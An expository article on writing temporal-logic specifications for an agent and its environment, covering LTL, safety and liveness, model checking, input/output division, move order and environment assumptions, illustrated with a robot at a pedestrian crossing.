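# Specifying an agent and its environment in temporal logic

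## What a temporal-logic specification says

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Engineers and computer scientists use it to write specifications, which state exactly what a system may and must do, so that a person or a program can check a design against them. The system can be a chip, a database or a robot. If it is an agent, something that observes its surroundings and acts on them, the specification has to cover the surroundings too, because whether an action is acceptable usually depends on what else is happening. The specification then describes the agent and its surroundings together, as a set of permitted histories.

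Until the late 1970s, proving a program correct mostly meant showing that any run whose input met a stated precondition ended with output that met a stated postcondition. This works for a sorting routine but is of little use for an operating system, which is meant to keep running and so has no final output. For such programs, Pnueli (1977) wrote in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, halting is "rather an abnormal situation". Their correctness depends on what they do while running. For example, whenever a user's program requests a resource, the system must eventually grant it. Pnueli adapted tense logic to any system that has a set of states, an initial state, and a relation between each state and its possible successors. The paper's examples include programs that drive robots. According to Merz, in *Formal specification and verification*, others had suggested temporal logic for program proofs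 earlier in the decade, but Pnueli showed how well it suits reactive systems, which keep responding to their surroundings.

### States, traces and formulas

A robot waits at a pedestrian crossing and drives in when it can. The variable p is true when a person is in the crossing, s is true when the robot's sensor reports someone, and m is true when the robot moves in. Statements like these, which are either true or false at a given moment, are called atomic propositions. A state is an assignment of a value to every variable at one moment, so three Boolean variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each state can be written as the set of variables that are true in it. In {p, s}, a person is in the crossing, the sensor reports someone and the robot stays put. In { }, the crossing is empty, the sensor reports no one and the robot stays put. The person and the sensor's report need separate variables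 because the sensor can be wrong. In {p}, for example, someone is in the crossing and the sensor has missed them. The specification doesn't cover anything without a variable, such as the robot's speed or the weather.

A trace is a sequence of states, one per step, recording one possible history. In linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the most widely used logics of the family, traces are infinite and a formula is true or false of a single trace. Number the positions on the trace 0, 1, 2 and so on. The truth conditions, much as Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, set them out, are these:

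- An atomic proposition such as p is true at position i when it is true in the state at i.
- X φ ("next") is true at i when φ is true at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i when φ is true at some position k ≥ i.
- G φ ("always") is true at i when φ is true at every position k ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i when ψ is true at some position k ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, k.

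The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) work as usual at each position, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F m is already true if the robot is moving now. The formula φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds at every position. Pnueli's paper had only F and G; X and U came later.

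Most of the expressive power comes from nesting. F m requires one move. GF m requires that from every position, however late, there is still a move to come, which amounts to infinitely many moves. FG m requires that from some point on the robot never does anything but move. With that, the robot's two requirements fit on two lines:

G ¬(p ∧ m)

GF ¬s → GF m

The upper formula forbids the robot from ever moving into the crossing while a person is there. It rules out two of the eight states, {p, m} and {p, s, m}. The lower formula requires the robot to move again and again if the sensor keeps coming clear.

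Both are easy to evaluate by hand on traces that repeat. Trace A cycles through three states forever, and trace B cycles through two. The table lists the variables that are true at each step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | p, s | none | m | p, s | none | m |
| Trace B | p, s | none | p, s | none | p, s | none |

None of trace A's three states contains both p and m, so G ¬(p ∧ m) is true. The sensor is clear at steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on forever, so GF ¬s is true. The robot moves at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on forever, so GF m is also true, and the implication GF ¬s → GF m holds. Trace B satisfies G ¬(p ∧ m) trivially, because the robot never moves. For the same reason, GF m is false. But the sensor is clear at every odd step, so GF ¬s is true and the implication fails.

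If the sensor sticks and reports someone at every step, GF ¬s is false, so the implication is true and the robot may wait forever without violating its specification. The designer probably wanted this. The trace that alternates { } and {s, m} is less welcome. It meets both requirements, but the robot moves only when its sensor reports a person. GF ¬s → GF m does not require the moves to coincide with clear readings, so a designer who wants that has to state it explicitly.

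### Safety and liveness

Trace B shows why the robot needs two kinds of requirement. A parked robot harms nobody but is useless. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, gives the usual informal descriptions. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give precise definitions, in which a property is a set of traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that gives a trace in the set.

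G ¬(p ∧ m) is a safety property because the first state containing both p and m violates it, whatever happens afterward. GF ¬s → GF m is a liveness property because any finite beginning, even one in which the robot never moves, can be followed by trace A to give a trace that satisfies the formula. So an observer who has watched the robot sit at a clear crossing for a year has good reason to complain, but has not seen the formula violated.

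Many useful properties combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬m U ¬s requires the robot to stay put until the sensor is first clear, which is safety, and requires the sensor to be clear at some point, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds are proved differently. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while to prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever.

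The weakness of liveness properties is that "eventually" has no deadline. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers there met this problem in their own systems. A server slows for a moment, clients time out and retry, and the retries add load that slows the server further. The system will eventually make progress, so it meets its liveness property, but to customers it is down. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai discuss related failures in which a system stays degraded until someone intervenes, and argue that such behaviour does not fit neatly under safety or liveness. Alpern and Schneider's theorem covers every set of traces, so the difficulty probably lies less in the classification than in quantities such as load and delay that simple formulas leave out. Where a deadline is practical, adding one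 makes the requirement a safety property. G (¬s → (m ∨ X m ∨ XX m)) requires a move within two steps of every clear reading, and a robot that misses the deadline violates the formula at a definite moment. This requirement is also much harder to guarantee, since a person may step out just after the sensor clears.

### The model and the requirement

A formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it. A specification uses two such sets: the model, which contains the traces that can occur given how the agent and its environment work, and the requirement, which contains the traces that are acceptable. The system satisfies the requirement when every trace in the model is also in the requirement. Any trace in the model but not in the requirement is a counterexample.

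A program and a property are both sets of traces, so the same language can describe them. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of 233,344 and 233,577,899 by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. A formula M represents the program, and a formula P, of the form FG, represents the property that the two numbers eventually become equal to the divisor and remain so. The program is correct if M → P is true of every trace, so implication between the formulas expresses inclusion between the sets.

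Suppose we know only the robot's driving rule, G (m → ¬s), under which it moves only when the sensor reads clear. The model is then the set of all traces that obey the rule. This set does not lie inside G ¬(p ∧ m), because a trace can begin with {p, m} and still obey the rule. In that trace, the robot drives at a person the sensor has missed. If we narrow the model to traces in which the sensor reports everyone who is there, G (p → s), the inclusion holds, because a state with both p and m would need s to be true and false at once. The robot's rule is unchanged, so the proof depends on the added claim about the sensor, which logic cannot establish. GF ¬s → GF m fails in both cases, because the rule limits when the robot may move but never requires it to move, and trace B is still in the model.

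Any single trace satisfies either F m or ¬F m, but this model satisfies neither, because the robot moves on trace A and never moves on trace B. Failing to show that the robot will move therefore doesn't show that it won't.

Checking inclusion means checking every trace in the model, whereas a test produces only the finite beginning of one trace. Even the toy robot has 8³⁵, or about 4 × 10³¹, conceivable sequences of 35 steps. But it has only eight states, and a search that records the states it has visited can check all of them for a forbidden one almost instantly. Model checking uses this idea to search automatically through all the states a finite model can reach.

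A model checker found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose customers' data in DynamoDB, a data store that Amazon launched in 2012. The shortest trace leading to the bug had 35 steps. One of DynamoDB's engineers had already run long stress tests on real hardware and extensive fault-injection tests in which messages were lost, duplicated and reordered. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which caught several early bugs. Newcombe and colleagues report this as a case history from their own company, with no controlled comparison, but a bug that survived that much testing is hard to dismiss. They also report that model checking missed a liveness bug in an internal lock manager because nobody had set it up to check liveness.

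### Traces that end and futures that branch

Some agents finish their task, such as a robot with one parcel to deliver, so their traces have a last state. For these agents, De Giacomo and Vardi study LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates it on finite traces. X φ now requires that a next state exist, so it is false at the last state whatever φ is. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) calls this difference "subtle (but consequential)". G ¬(p ∧ m) keeps its meaning up to the end of the trace, but GF ¬s → GF m does not. On a finite trace GF φ is true exactly when φ is true in the last state, so the formula requires only that the robot be moving at the end if the sensor is clear then. A robot that crossed a hundred times and then paused at a clear crossing as the trace ended would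 fail, and one that moved only at the last step would pass. Repeating the final state for ever, as Alpern and Schneider do for programs that halt, gives the same odd result. A designer moving to LTLf therefore has to rewrite such requirements, for instance as G (¬s → F m), which requires the robot to move at or after every clear reading, by the end of the trace. An advantage of LTLf is that its formulas translate into ordinary finite automata, which software can minimise efficiently, whereas Weinhuber and colleagues describe a key step in handling the automata for infinite traces as notoriously difficult.

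The other choice concerns the shape of time. LTL is a linear-time logic, so each formula is about one future, the one that actually happens. Emerson and Lei observe in *Modalities for Model Checking* that using a formula as a specification implicitly adds "for every possible trace". In branching time a state has many futures, all equally real. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier before each temporal operator, A for "on every future" and E for "on some future". AG EF m then means that wherever the robot gets to, it remains possible for it to move later. No LTL formula has that meaning, because a set of traces that satisfies an LTL requirement still satisfies it when some traces are removed, whereas removing the traces on which the robot moves makes moving impossible. CTL, in turn, cannot express FG ¬m, the requirement that the robot eventually stop for good. Lamport proved that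 neither of two simple logics of linear and branching time can express everything the other can. He preferred linear time for concurrent programs, where the concern is what will actually happen, and branching time for nondeterministic ones, where the concern is what could happen. In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, Emerson and Halpern responded with CTL*, in which a quantifier can stand before any linear-time formula, so a designer can use both approaches. The difference matters for the crossing robot because a model can satisfy AG EF m and still contain trace B, on which the robot never moves although it always could.

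## Deciding which changes belong to the agent

Suppose the crossing robot's trace reaches the forbidden state {p, m}. If the previous state was {p}, the robot started moving with a person in front of it. If it was {m}, a person walked out in front of a moving robot. G ¬(p ∧ m) is false in both cases. We know that the robot sets m and the world sets p only from the English description of the variables, because neither the formula nor the trace records it.

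Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications* (1993), show how much this omission matters with a pair of circuits. One is a clock that puts out an increasing sequence of values and does not advance until the rest of the circuit has acknowledged reading the current one, by flipping a bit called ack. A correct trace begins like this:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
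| clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other circuit, an "anti-clock", flips ack and relies on its environment to advance the clock. Its correct traces contain exactly the same states as the clock's, but neither circuit can replace the other. Two clocks wired together get stuck after the first tick, because neither ever flips ack, and two anti-clocks never start.

Not every specification needs to separate an agent from its environment. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, mostly uses a single formula to describe a program and its environment both acting correctly. For his purposes, it doesn't matter whether an error comes from the programmer misunderstanding the code or its environment. He thinks the separation matters when an engineer builds on a component from elsewhere and needs to know whose part failed, though reusable components with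 precise enough specifications don't seem to exist yet. Specifying an agent gives the designer another reason to separate the two. Whether any robot could meet the requirements at the crossing depends on what the robot controls, which the set of permitted state sequences does not specify.

### Dividing the variables or labelling the steps

The simpler remedy is to assign each variable to one side, so that the agent makes all changes to its output variables and the environment makes all changes to the rest. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) accordingly defines a specification as a formula together with two disjoint sets of variables, one for each side. In the crossing example, m belongs to the robot, and p and s belong to the environment. This holds for s even if the sensor is bolted to the robot, because the robot's control program does not choose what the sensor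 reports. The agent therefore includes only what the designer gets to decide, which may be less than the whole machine.

Ownership does not determine how a variable behaves when no rule mentions it. Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016) point out in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* that a variable in a programming language keeps its value until the program assigns a new one, while a variable in a logical formula may take any value at any step unless something constrains it. If a specification never mentions the robot's headlights, they stay as they are under the programming convention but may switch on or off at any step under the logical one. Their language has a keyword for choosing the convention for each variable.

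Variables can't be divided cleanly into inputs and outputs when the agent and the environment both write to the same one. Abadi and Lamport's example is the single statement x := x + 1, specified as a system whose environment is the rest of the program. Other parts of the program also change x, so x is both an input and an output. Similarly, the crossing might have a request lamp that pedestrians switch on with a button and the robot switches off. A designer can often remove the overlap. *Conjoining Specifications* uses a handshake protocol in which a sender flips one bit to send a value and the receiver flips another to acknowledge it, so a value is waiting exactly when the bits differ. The lamp could work the same way, with one bit for the button, one for the robot, and the lamp lit while they differ. This helps less with x := x + 1, because the aim there is to specify the statement as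 it stands.

Labelling each step with whoever made it avoids the problem. A trace then alternates states and agents:

s₀ —a₁→ s₁ —a₂→ s₂ —a₃→ …

Here a₁ is the agent responsible for the change from s₀ to s₁, and "agent" means anything that can change the state, even a single machine instruction. The designer assigns some agents to the system and the rest to the environment. These two labels are enough for a single specification, but combining several components requires more labels because a step by one component is an environment step for all the others.

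A safety property is always broken at a definite step, so the label on that step also shows who broke it. The robot breaks G ¬(p ∧ m) in {p} —robot→ {p, m}, and the world breaks it in {m} —world→ {p, m}. Abadi and Lamport say that a safety property constrains only the system if only the system's agents can break it. G ¬(p ∧ m) fails this test because a pedestrian can break it, so no robot can guarantee it without some assumption about pedestrians.

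Labels make the model more complicated, and formulas about variables alone cannot refer to them. In *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), Abadi and Lamport went back to input and output variables, remarking that their work with agents had lacked practical proof rules for hidden variables and for fairness, the liveness conditions that keep a component moving. *Conjoining Specifications* suggests a formula that identifies the agent's steps by comparing the state before with the state after. This works unless the agent and its environment can make the same change, such as x := x + 1. A designer can also store the label in the state. *Sedeve-Kit, a Specification-Driven Development Framework for Building Distributed Systems* (2025) adds a variable to every specification that records the action's name, whether it is input, output or internal, and which machine took it. If r means that the lamp is lit and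 a names whoever made the latest change, then G ((r ∧ X ¬r) → X (a = robot)) requires that only the robot switch the lamp off. However, a model checker then has to treat two otherwise identical states as different when their labels differ.

### What counts as a step

So far a trace has been a sequence of states, but some formalisms record a sequence of actions instead, such as key presses. In principle the two are equivalent, since an action can be modelled as a change of state, and a state as a class of action histories. With actions, the designer can easily separate the agent's from the world's, although actions that both perform jointly need finer distinctions. Abadi and Lamport still prefer states, because states make designers look more closely at what they are modelling. For example, a specification that treats typing a character as one action cannot describe a typist who presses a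 second key before releasing the first. Modelling the press and release as separate changes of state makes this overlap explicit, so the designer has to deal with it. A single action called "cross" would likewise hide whatever happens while the robot is halfway over.

The designer must also decide whether both sides may change their variables in the same step. In trace A of the previous section, {p, s} follows {m}, so the robot stops moving and a person appears at the same instant. An interleaved model forbids such steps. For the robot, the ban is

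G ((m ↔ X m) ∨ ((p ↔ X p) ∧ (s ↔ X s)))

which requires that in every step either m stays the same or p and s both do. The double change now takes two steps, and their order matters. The sequence {m}, { }, {p, s} is harmless, but {m}, {p, s, m}, {p, s} passes through a forbidden state. Trace A skips over this danger. Abadi and Lamport advise using one step for changes that are directly linked. For independent changes they leave the choice open, though they have usually found interleaved specifications easier to write and reason about, and adequate if the steps are fine enough.

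Interleaving causes trouble when someone combines specifications written separately. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues that hold up to N items each and want to prove that the pair behaves like one queue of 2N + 1, where the extra item is in transit between them. The first queue's specification does not mention the pair's output, and the second's does not mention the pair's input, so together they allow the first queue to accept an item in the same step as the second releases one. The interleaved specification of the large queue forbids that step, so the proof fails until they add a premise that no two components change their outputs at once. Specifications that allow simultaneous steps do not need this premise, but they need an extra action for accepting one item while releasing another.

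Whichever the designer chooses, the specification should allow steps in which none of its own variables change. Lamport explains why with a clock that shows hours and minutes. Suppose its specification requires the minutes to advance at every step. If we now add a display of seconds, the specification becomes false, because in 59 steps out of 60 only the seconds change. The seconds could even be on a phone in somebody's pocket. To fix this, he replaces G Next, where Next is the rule for advancing the display, with

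G (Next ∨ (hr′ = hr ∧ min′ = min))

in which hr′ and min′ are the values in the next state. A step that leaves the variables unchanged is called a stuttering step. Lamport, in *Stuttering Steps*, compares a trace to a video. A camera with a higher frame rate shows the same state on more frames, and the result is still a valid video of the same system.

Stuttering also lets the environment act. In TLA, Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions, a component's specification lists the changes the component may make to its own variables and permits every step that leaves those variables unchanged. The environment can act during those steps. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), this is what makes it possible to compose separate modules. But it also means the clock above may stutter forever, so the designer must add a liveness requirement if the clock has to keep running. Stuttering also makes step counts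 meaningless unless each step is a tick of a clock that both sides share. For example, the deadline from the previous section, G (¬s → (m ∨ X m ∨ XX m)), can change from true to false when someone inserts a few idle steps between the clear reading and the move.

### Visible and hidden variables

A step that changes nothing visible may still change something inside the agent. Only the interface matters to the outside world, but a specification is often easiest to write with some internal memory. Abadi and Lamport's queue has an internal variable q, the list of items accepted but not yet sent. The finished specification requires, in effect, only that some sequence of values for q fit what happens on the visible channels, so a queue that stores its items in another way can still satisfy it. The crossing robot could likewise keep its last sensor reading in a hidden variable. In the standard form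 of such specifications, the environment never changes hidden variables. This is reasonable for a queue, but not for an agent whose internal state the world can change.

The specification must also assign responsibility for the initial state, which no step produces. In *Composing Specifications* the environment chooses every visible initial value, including those of the system's outputs, so the robot could start out already moving toward a person. In *Conjoining Specifications* each component sets the initial values of its own outputs, which is the convention the robot needs.

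### Who moves first

On a shared clock, the agent and the environment each set their variables once per step, and the specification must state which moves first. A strategy is a rule that determines the agent's next output from the inputs so far, and a specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does within its permitted range. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) expresses the order of moves as a difference of one index. The agent's output at step i may depend on inputs up to and including step i if the environment moves first, but only on inputs up to step i − 1 if the agent moves first. Computer scientists call the agent a Mealy machine in the first case and a Moore machine in the second.

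If the robot has a perfect sensor, s ↔ p holds at every step. Its two requirements are still G ¬(p ∧ m) and GF ¬s → GF m. If the world moves first, the robot reads s and then chooses m in the same step, and the rule m = ¬s meets both requirements. The robot moves only when the sensor is clear, so it never moves while someone is there. If the sensor is clear infinitely often, the robot moves infinitely often.

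If the robot has to choose before it gets the sensor's report, no rule works, even with a perfect sensor. Suppose the environment always sets p and s equal to m. If the robot ever moves, someone is in the crossing at that step, so G ¬(p ∧ m) is false. If it never moves, the crossing stays empty forever, so GF ¬s is true and GF m is false.

Ehlers (2011), in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis*, illustrates the point with one formula. An agent with input r and output g can satisfy G (r ↔ g) if it sees r first, and otherwise has to guess. Moving second never hurts the agent, because it can ignore the extra information. The right order depends on whether the real agent can react within one step. Bansal, Namjoshi and Sa'ar, in *Synthesis Of Asynchronous Reactive Programs From Temporal Specifications*, consider agent-first order the better model of software, where the output is part of the program's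 state. Agent-first order also seems safer for a robot with brakes and a processing delay.

If the robot must choose its move before it receives the current sensor reading, it needs advance warning of people in the crossing. We can provide this by replacing the perfect sensor with one that satisfies G (X p → s), which means it reports someone whenever a person will be in the crossing at the next step. The robot then stays still at step 0 and moves at each later step exactly when the sensor reported no one at the previous step.

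| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the crossing (p) | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sensor reports someone (s) | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot moves (m) | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Whenever the robot moves at step i + 1, the sensor was clear at step i, so nobody is in the crossing at step i + 1. No reading covers step 0, so the robot has to wait then. Every clear reading leads to a move one step later, so infinitely many clear readings give infinitely many moves. At step 1 the robot moves while the sensor is reporting someone, which is the state {s, m}. The previous section treated this state as unwelcome, but it is harmless with this sensor because the report is about step 2.

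The order of moves is therefore part of the specification. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) lists it alongside the required properties and the division of variables. Synthesis tools, which construct a strategy automatically, have used different defaults. Of the four publicly available tools that Ehlers surveyed, Anzu has the environment move first, while Lily and Acacia have the agent move first. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a mechanical conversion. A formula is realizable with the environment first exactly when the formula obtained by replacing every output o with X o is realizable with the agent first. For example, the conversion turns G ¬(p ∧ m) into G ¬(p ∧ X m), which forbids the robot to move one step after a person was in the crossing, whether or not anyone is there at the time of the move. The conversion only records each output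 one position later, so a designer who read the new formula as a safety requirement for a slower robot would get a robot that moves based on outdated readings.

In an interleaved model, the agent may also miss what happens between its turns. The game in *Composing Specifications* lets the environment take any finite number of steps before the system can take one. The crossing can then clear and fill again before each of the robot's turns. GF ¬s is true, but a person is in front of the robot every time it could act, so even a perfect sensor does not help. Bansal and colleagues discuss a specification with the same weakness, FG x ↔ FG y, which requires the output y to settle on true exactly when the input x does. On a shared clock, the program can satisfy it by copying x with a delay of one step. Suppose instead that the program reads x only at odd steps and finds it true each time. Its output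 must be the same whether x was true or false at the even steps, but the specification requires different outputs in the two cases.

### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

It helps to record which side sets each variable and which side reads it. If neither side sets a variable, the results of model checking will depend on how the notation treats variables that the rules don't mention. Suppose a robot has a cargo door that neither side's rules mention. If the notation lets unmentioned variables change freely, the model checker will return counterexamples in which the door opens and shuts arbitrarily. If it keeps their values fixed, a proof may succeed only because the door never opens. This second problem is worse because people are unlikely to investigate a successful proof.

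When an agent and its environment can both change a variable, their specifications can contradict each other. Suppose the robot's specification allows the request lamp to change only from on to off, because that is the change the robot makes, and the environment's specification allows only the reverse. Together, they prevent the lamp from ever changing, although each seems sensible alone. If the lamp starts off, any requirement about what happens after a request is vacuously true because no request ever occurs. If the specifications also disagree about the lamp's initial value, no trace satisfies both. Abadi and Lamport note that an inconsistent specification implies every property but represents no system.

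The remaining mistake is to let the agent read something it could not sense. The rule m = ¬p keeps the robot out of an occupied crossing even when its sensor is broken. No robot can follow it, though, because the robot can read s and not p. A synthesis tool may still produce this rule, because many tools, including the one that Filippidis and colleagues built, solve games with full information, in which each side sees all the variables. If the sensor can be wrong, the designer therefore has to divide the variables between the agent and the world and also mark p as one that the robot neither sets nor reads. The agent cannot read future inputs either. G (y ↔ X x) requires the current output to equal the next input, which Bansal and colleagues say would take clairvoyance, whereas G (x ↔ X y) only requires the agent to repeat what it last read. A robot can stop whenever someone is about to step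 out only if it has an input that reports this in time, as the robot with the early-warning sensor does.

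## Stating what the environment may do

If the crossing robot's sensor may miss people, the only robot certain to avoid {p, m} is one that never moves. Simpler devices have the same problem. Abadi and Lamport mention a circuit whose input wires should each carry 0 or 1. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between, the circuit's output may also be out of range. A hardware queue can also behave unpredictably if its inputs change when the protocol forbids it, so a specification requiring it to work properly even then would be "difficult or impossible to implement".

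The designer therefore states an assumption E about the environment and a guarantee M that the agent must meet if E holds. The obvious way to combine them is E → M. For the robot, this could be G (p → s) → G ¬(p ∧ m), meaning that if the sensor always reports everyone present, the robot never moves into an occupied crossing.

Writing the assumption G (p → s) does not repair a faulty sensor, and only testing the sensor and monitoring it in operation can show whether the assumption is true. *A Logical View of Composition* explains that nobody can require the environment to operate correctly, but the system has no obligations when the environment fails to do so. This is why E is on the left of the arrow. No robot could guarantee E ∧ M, because a faulty sensor would make it false. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, states the general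 result that a specification is unrealizable exactly when it constrains the environment.

### When the guarantee must hold

E → M is true or false of a whole trace, so it doesn't matter whether E or M is violated first. Suppose the robot drives into a person whom the sensor has reported, and one step later the sensor misses someone. E is false on this trace, so E → M is true, even though the sensor was working when the robot hit the person.

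Abadi and Lamport first dealt with this in 1993 by taking only the "realizable part" of E → M as the specification. They later decided this was a mistake and replaced the implication with a stronger condition, which requires M to hold at least one step longer than E. More exactly, E → M must be true, and for every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, M must hold for the first n + 1. A formula "holds for the first n states" if some continuation of those states satisfies it. An intermediate condition requires M to hold for the first n states whenever E does.

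The table compares the three on traces that begin with the states shown, where E is G (p → s) and M is G ¬(p ∧ m). The results don't depend on how the traces continue.

| Steps 0 and 1 | E → M | M holds as long as E | M holds one step longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, s, m}, {p} | true | false | false |
| { }, {p, m} | true | true | false |
| {p}, {p, m} | true | true | true |

In the middle row, the sensor misses a person at the same step as the robot drives at them. If the world moves first on a shared clock and the robot reads only s, the robot cannot know the person is there. The strongest condition is false here, which would make the robot responsible for the sensor's failure, so "as long as" suits this order of moves better. Abadi and Lamport mostly use interleaved models, in which they expect no single step to break both E and M, so the two conditions are equivalent there. They chose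 "one step longer" because it gives simpler rules for combining components that rely on each other.

They also argue that E → M and the stronger condition allow the same implementations. A system could exploit the extra freedom in E → M only by predicting that its environment will break E, which it cannot do because it does not control the environment. This argument is convincing for most assumptions, but it fails if the system can make the environment break E.

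### Assumptions that the agent can break

Suppose the robot's own body trips its sensor, so that whenever the robot moves, the sensor reports something at the next step. The designer adds this fact to E, along with the expectation that the sensor keeps coming clear:

E = G (p → s) ∧ G (m → X s) ∧ GF ¬s

M = G ¬(p ∧ m) ∧ GF m

The robot's old progress requirement was GF ¬s → GF m. The condition GF ¬s is now part of E, so M contains GF m on its own. As before, the world moves first and the robot reads s before choosing m.

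A robot that moves at every step satisfies E → M. Its body trips the sensor at every step from step 1 on, so GF ¬s is false, which makes E false and the implication true. The robot does not need to predict that the environment will break E, because its own movement ensures this. It can hit everyone who enters the crossing and still meet its specification.

Abadi and Lamport's stronger condition rules out this robot. When the robot hits its first reported pedestrian, the states so far are still consistent with E, since the robot could stop and the sensor could then clear. M has already failed, so the condition is false. But the condition protects only the safety part of M. An agent that makes a liveness assumption false without doing anything unsafe can still satisfy the condition without making the progress M requires.

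A better repair is to change the assumption. GF ¬s promises clear readings whatever the robot does, which no sensor of this kind can deliver. The designer can replace it with

FG ¬m → GF ¬s

which promises that the sensor will keep coming clear if the robot eventually stops moving for good. The robot that always moves now fails. FG ¬m is false, so the new promise holds trivially, and the world can put a person in the crossing at step 0 with the sensor reporting them. E is true and M is false.

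The rule m = ¬s, under which the robot moves exactly when the sensor is clear, now works. It is safe because the sensor detects everyone who is there. It also makes progress. If the robot eventually stopped moving for good, the sensor would be clear infinitely often, and each clear reading would make the robot move, a contradiction. So GF m holds. In an empty crossing with a prompt sensor, this robot moves at every other step, waiting in between for its own reading to clear.

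The repair requires no more progress than before. FG ¬m → GF ¬s is equivalent to GF m ∨ GF ¬s, and (GF m ∨ GF ¬s) → GF m simplifies to the old requirement, GF ¬s → GF m. The two versions of E differ when the robot moves for ever and the sensor eventually sticks. In that case the faulty E removed every requirement on the robot, including the one not to hit people, and the repaired E does not. Abadi and Lamport's practical advice, which also prevents the problem, is to keep E a safety property and write any fairness assumption inside the guarantee, as a condition on progress alone.

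### Strategies and realizability

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) makes these comparisons between robots exact. It defines strategies for both the agent and the environment. An environment strategy determines the environment's next move from the agent's earlier moves. One strategy for each side determines a single infinite trace. An agent strategy realizes a formula if the trace satisfies the formula whichever strategy the environment uses. Similarly, the environment can realize a formula if it has a strategy that makes the trace satisfy the formula whichever strategy the agent uses.

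Pnueli and Rosner posed the problem of finding such strategies for LTL in 1989. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) write in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that two earlier attempts to derive programs from temporal specifications checked only whether a formula was satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. For the robot, this would amount to letting the designer choose what the pedestrians do. The guarantee M is satisfiable, for instance by a trace on which the robot always moves and nobody ever comes. Without an assumption, M is not realizable, because a person may stand in the crossing for ever.

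Abadi, Lamport and Wolper treat a specification as an infinite game between the agent and its environment, and show that the specification is realizable exactly when the agent has a winning strategy. For a very broad class of specifications, including every LTL formula, either the agent or the environment has a winning strategy. So if a formula is unrealizable, a single environment strategy defeats every agent, and that strategy often shows the designer which assumption is missing. For M, the strategy is to put a person in the crossing and leave them there. It also follows that if each known, deterministic environment has some agent that satisfies the specification in it, then a single agent satisfies the specification in all of them.

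In their game, the environment can act at any time. Even the requirement that a register eventually equal 1 is unrealizable, because the environment can keep acting forever and prevent the system from setting the register. They therefore also define realizability under fairness, which counts only the runs on which a system that stays ready to act eventually does so. A designer who relies on this definition assumes that scheduling is fair to the system.

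### Which formulas can serve as assumptions

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* proposes that an assumption must be realizable by the environment, meaning that some environment strategy satisfies it whatever the agent does. Aminof and colleagues build in this requirement by defining an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. A formula stands for the set of strategies that enforce it, and the agent has to reach its goal only against those. "The agent eventually performs this action" is not an assumption about the environment, because the agent may never perform it.

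The faulty E fails the test because no environment can enforce GF ¬s against a robot that always trips the sensor. The repaired E passes because the environment can keep the crossing empty and have the sensor report something exactly when the robot moved at the previous step.

A planning domain describes which actions are available in each state and what they do. For example, it might say that a robot that moves from room 1 will next be in room 1 or room 4. Aminof and colleagues also treat the domain as an assumption about the environment. Their formula requires the environment to follow the domain's rules only until the agent takes an unavailable action. A formula that also required every action the agent takes to be available would not be a valid assumption, because no environment can force the agent to choose only available actions.

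An assumption can pass the test and still be exploitable. In the faulty E, suppose the designer replaces GF ¬s with F p → GF ¬s, which guarantees clear readings only if a person appears at some point. The environment can enforce this by keeping everyone away. But once somebody has appeared, the robot can make the formula false by moving for ever, so the robot that always moves once again satisfies E → M while hitting people. As a set of strategies, this assumption contains only environments in which nobody ever enters the crossing, which is not what the designer meant.

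A stricter test, known as well-separation, catches this by checking whether the agent could force the environment to break its assumptions from any state the environment can reach, not only from the start. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) run this test with an ordinary synthesis tool. They keep the assumptions, remove the agent's safety requirements and replace its goal with an impossible one. The agent can then win only by forcing the environment to break the assumptions, so any reachable state from which it can win is a warning.

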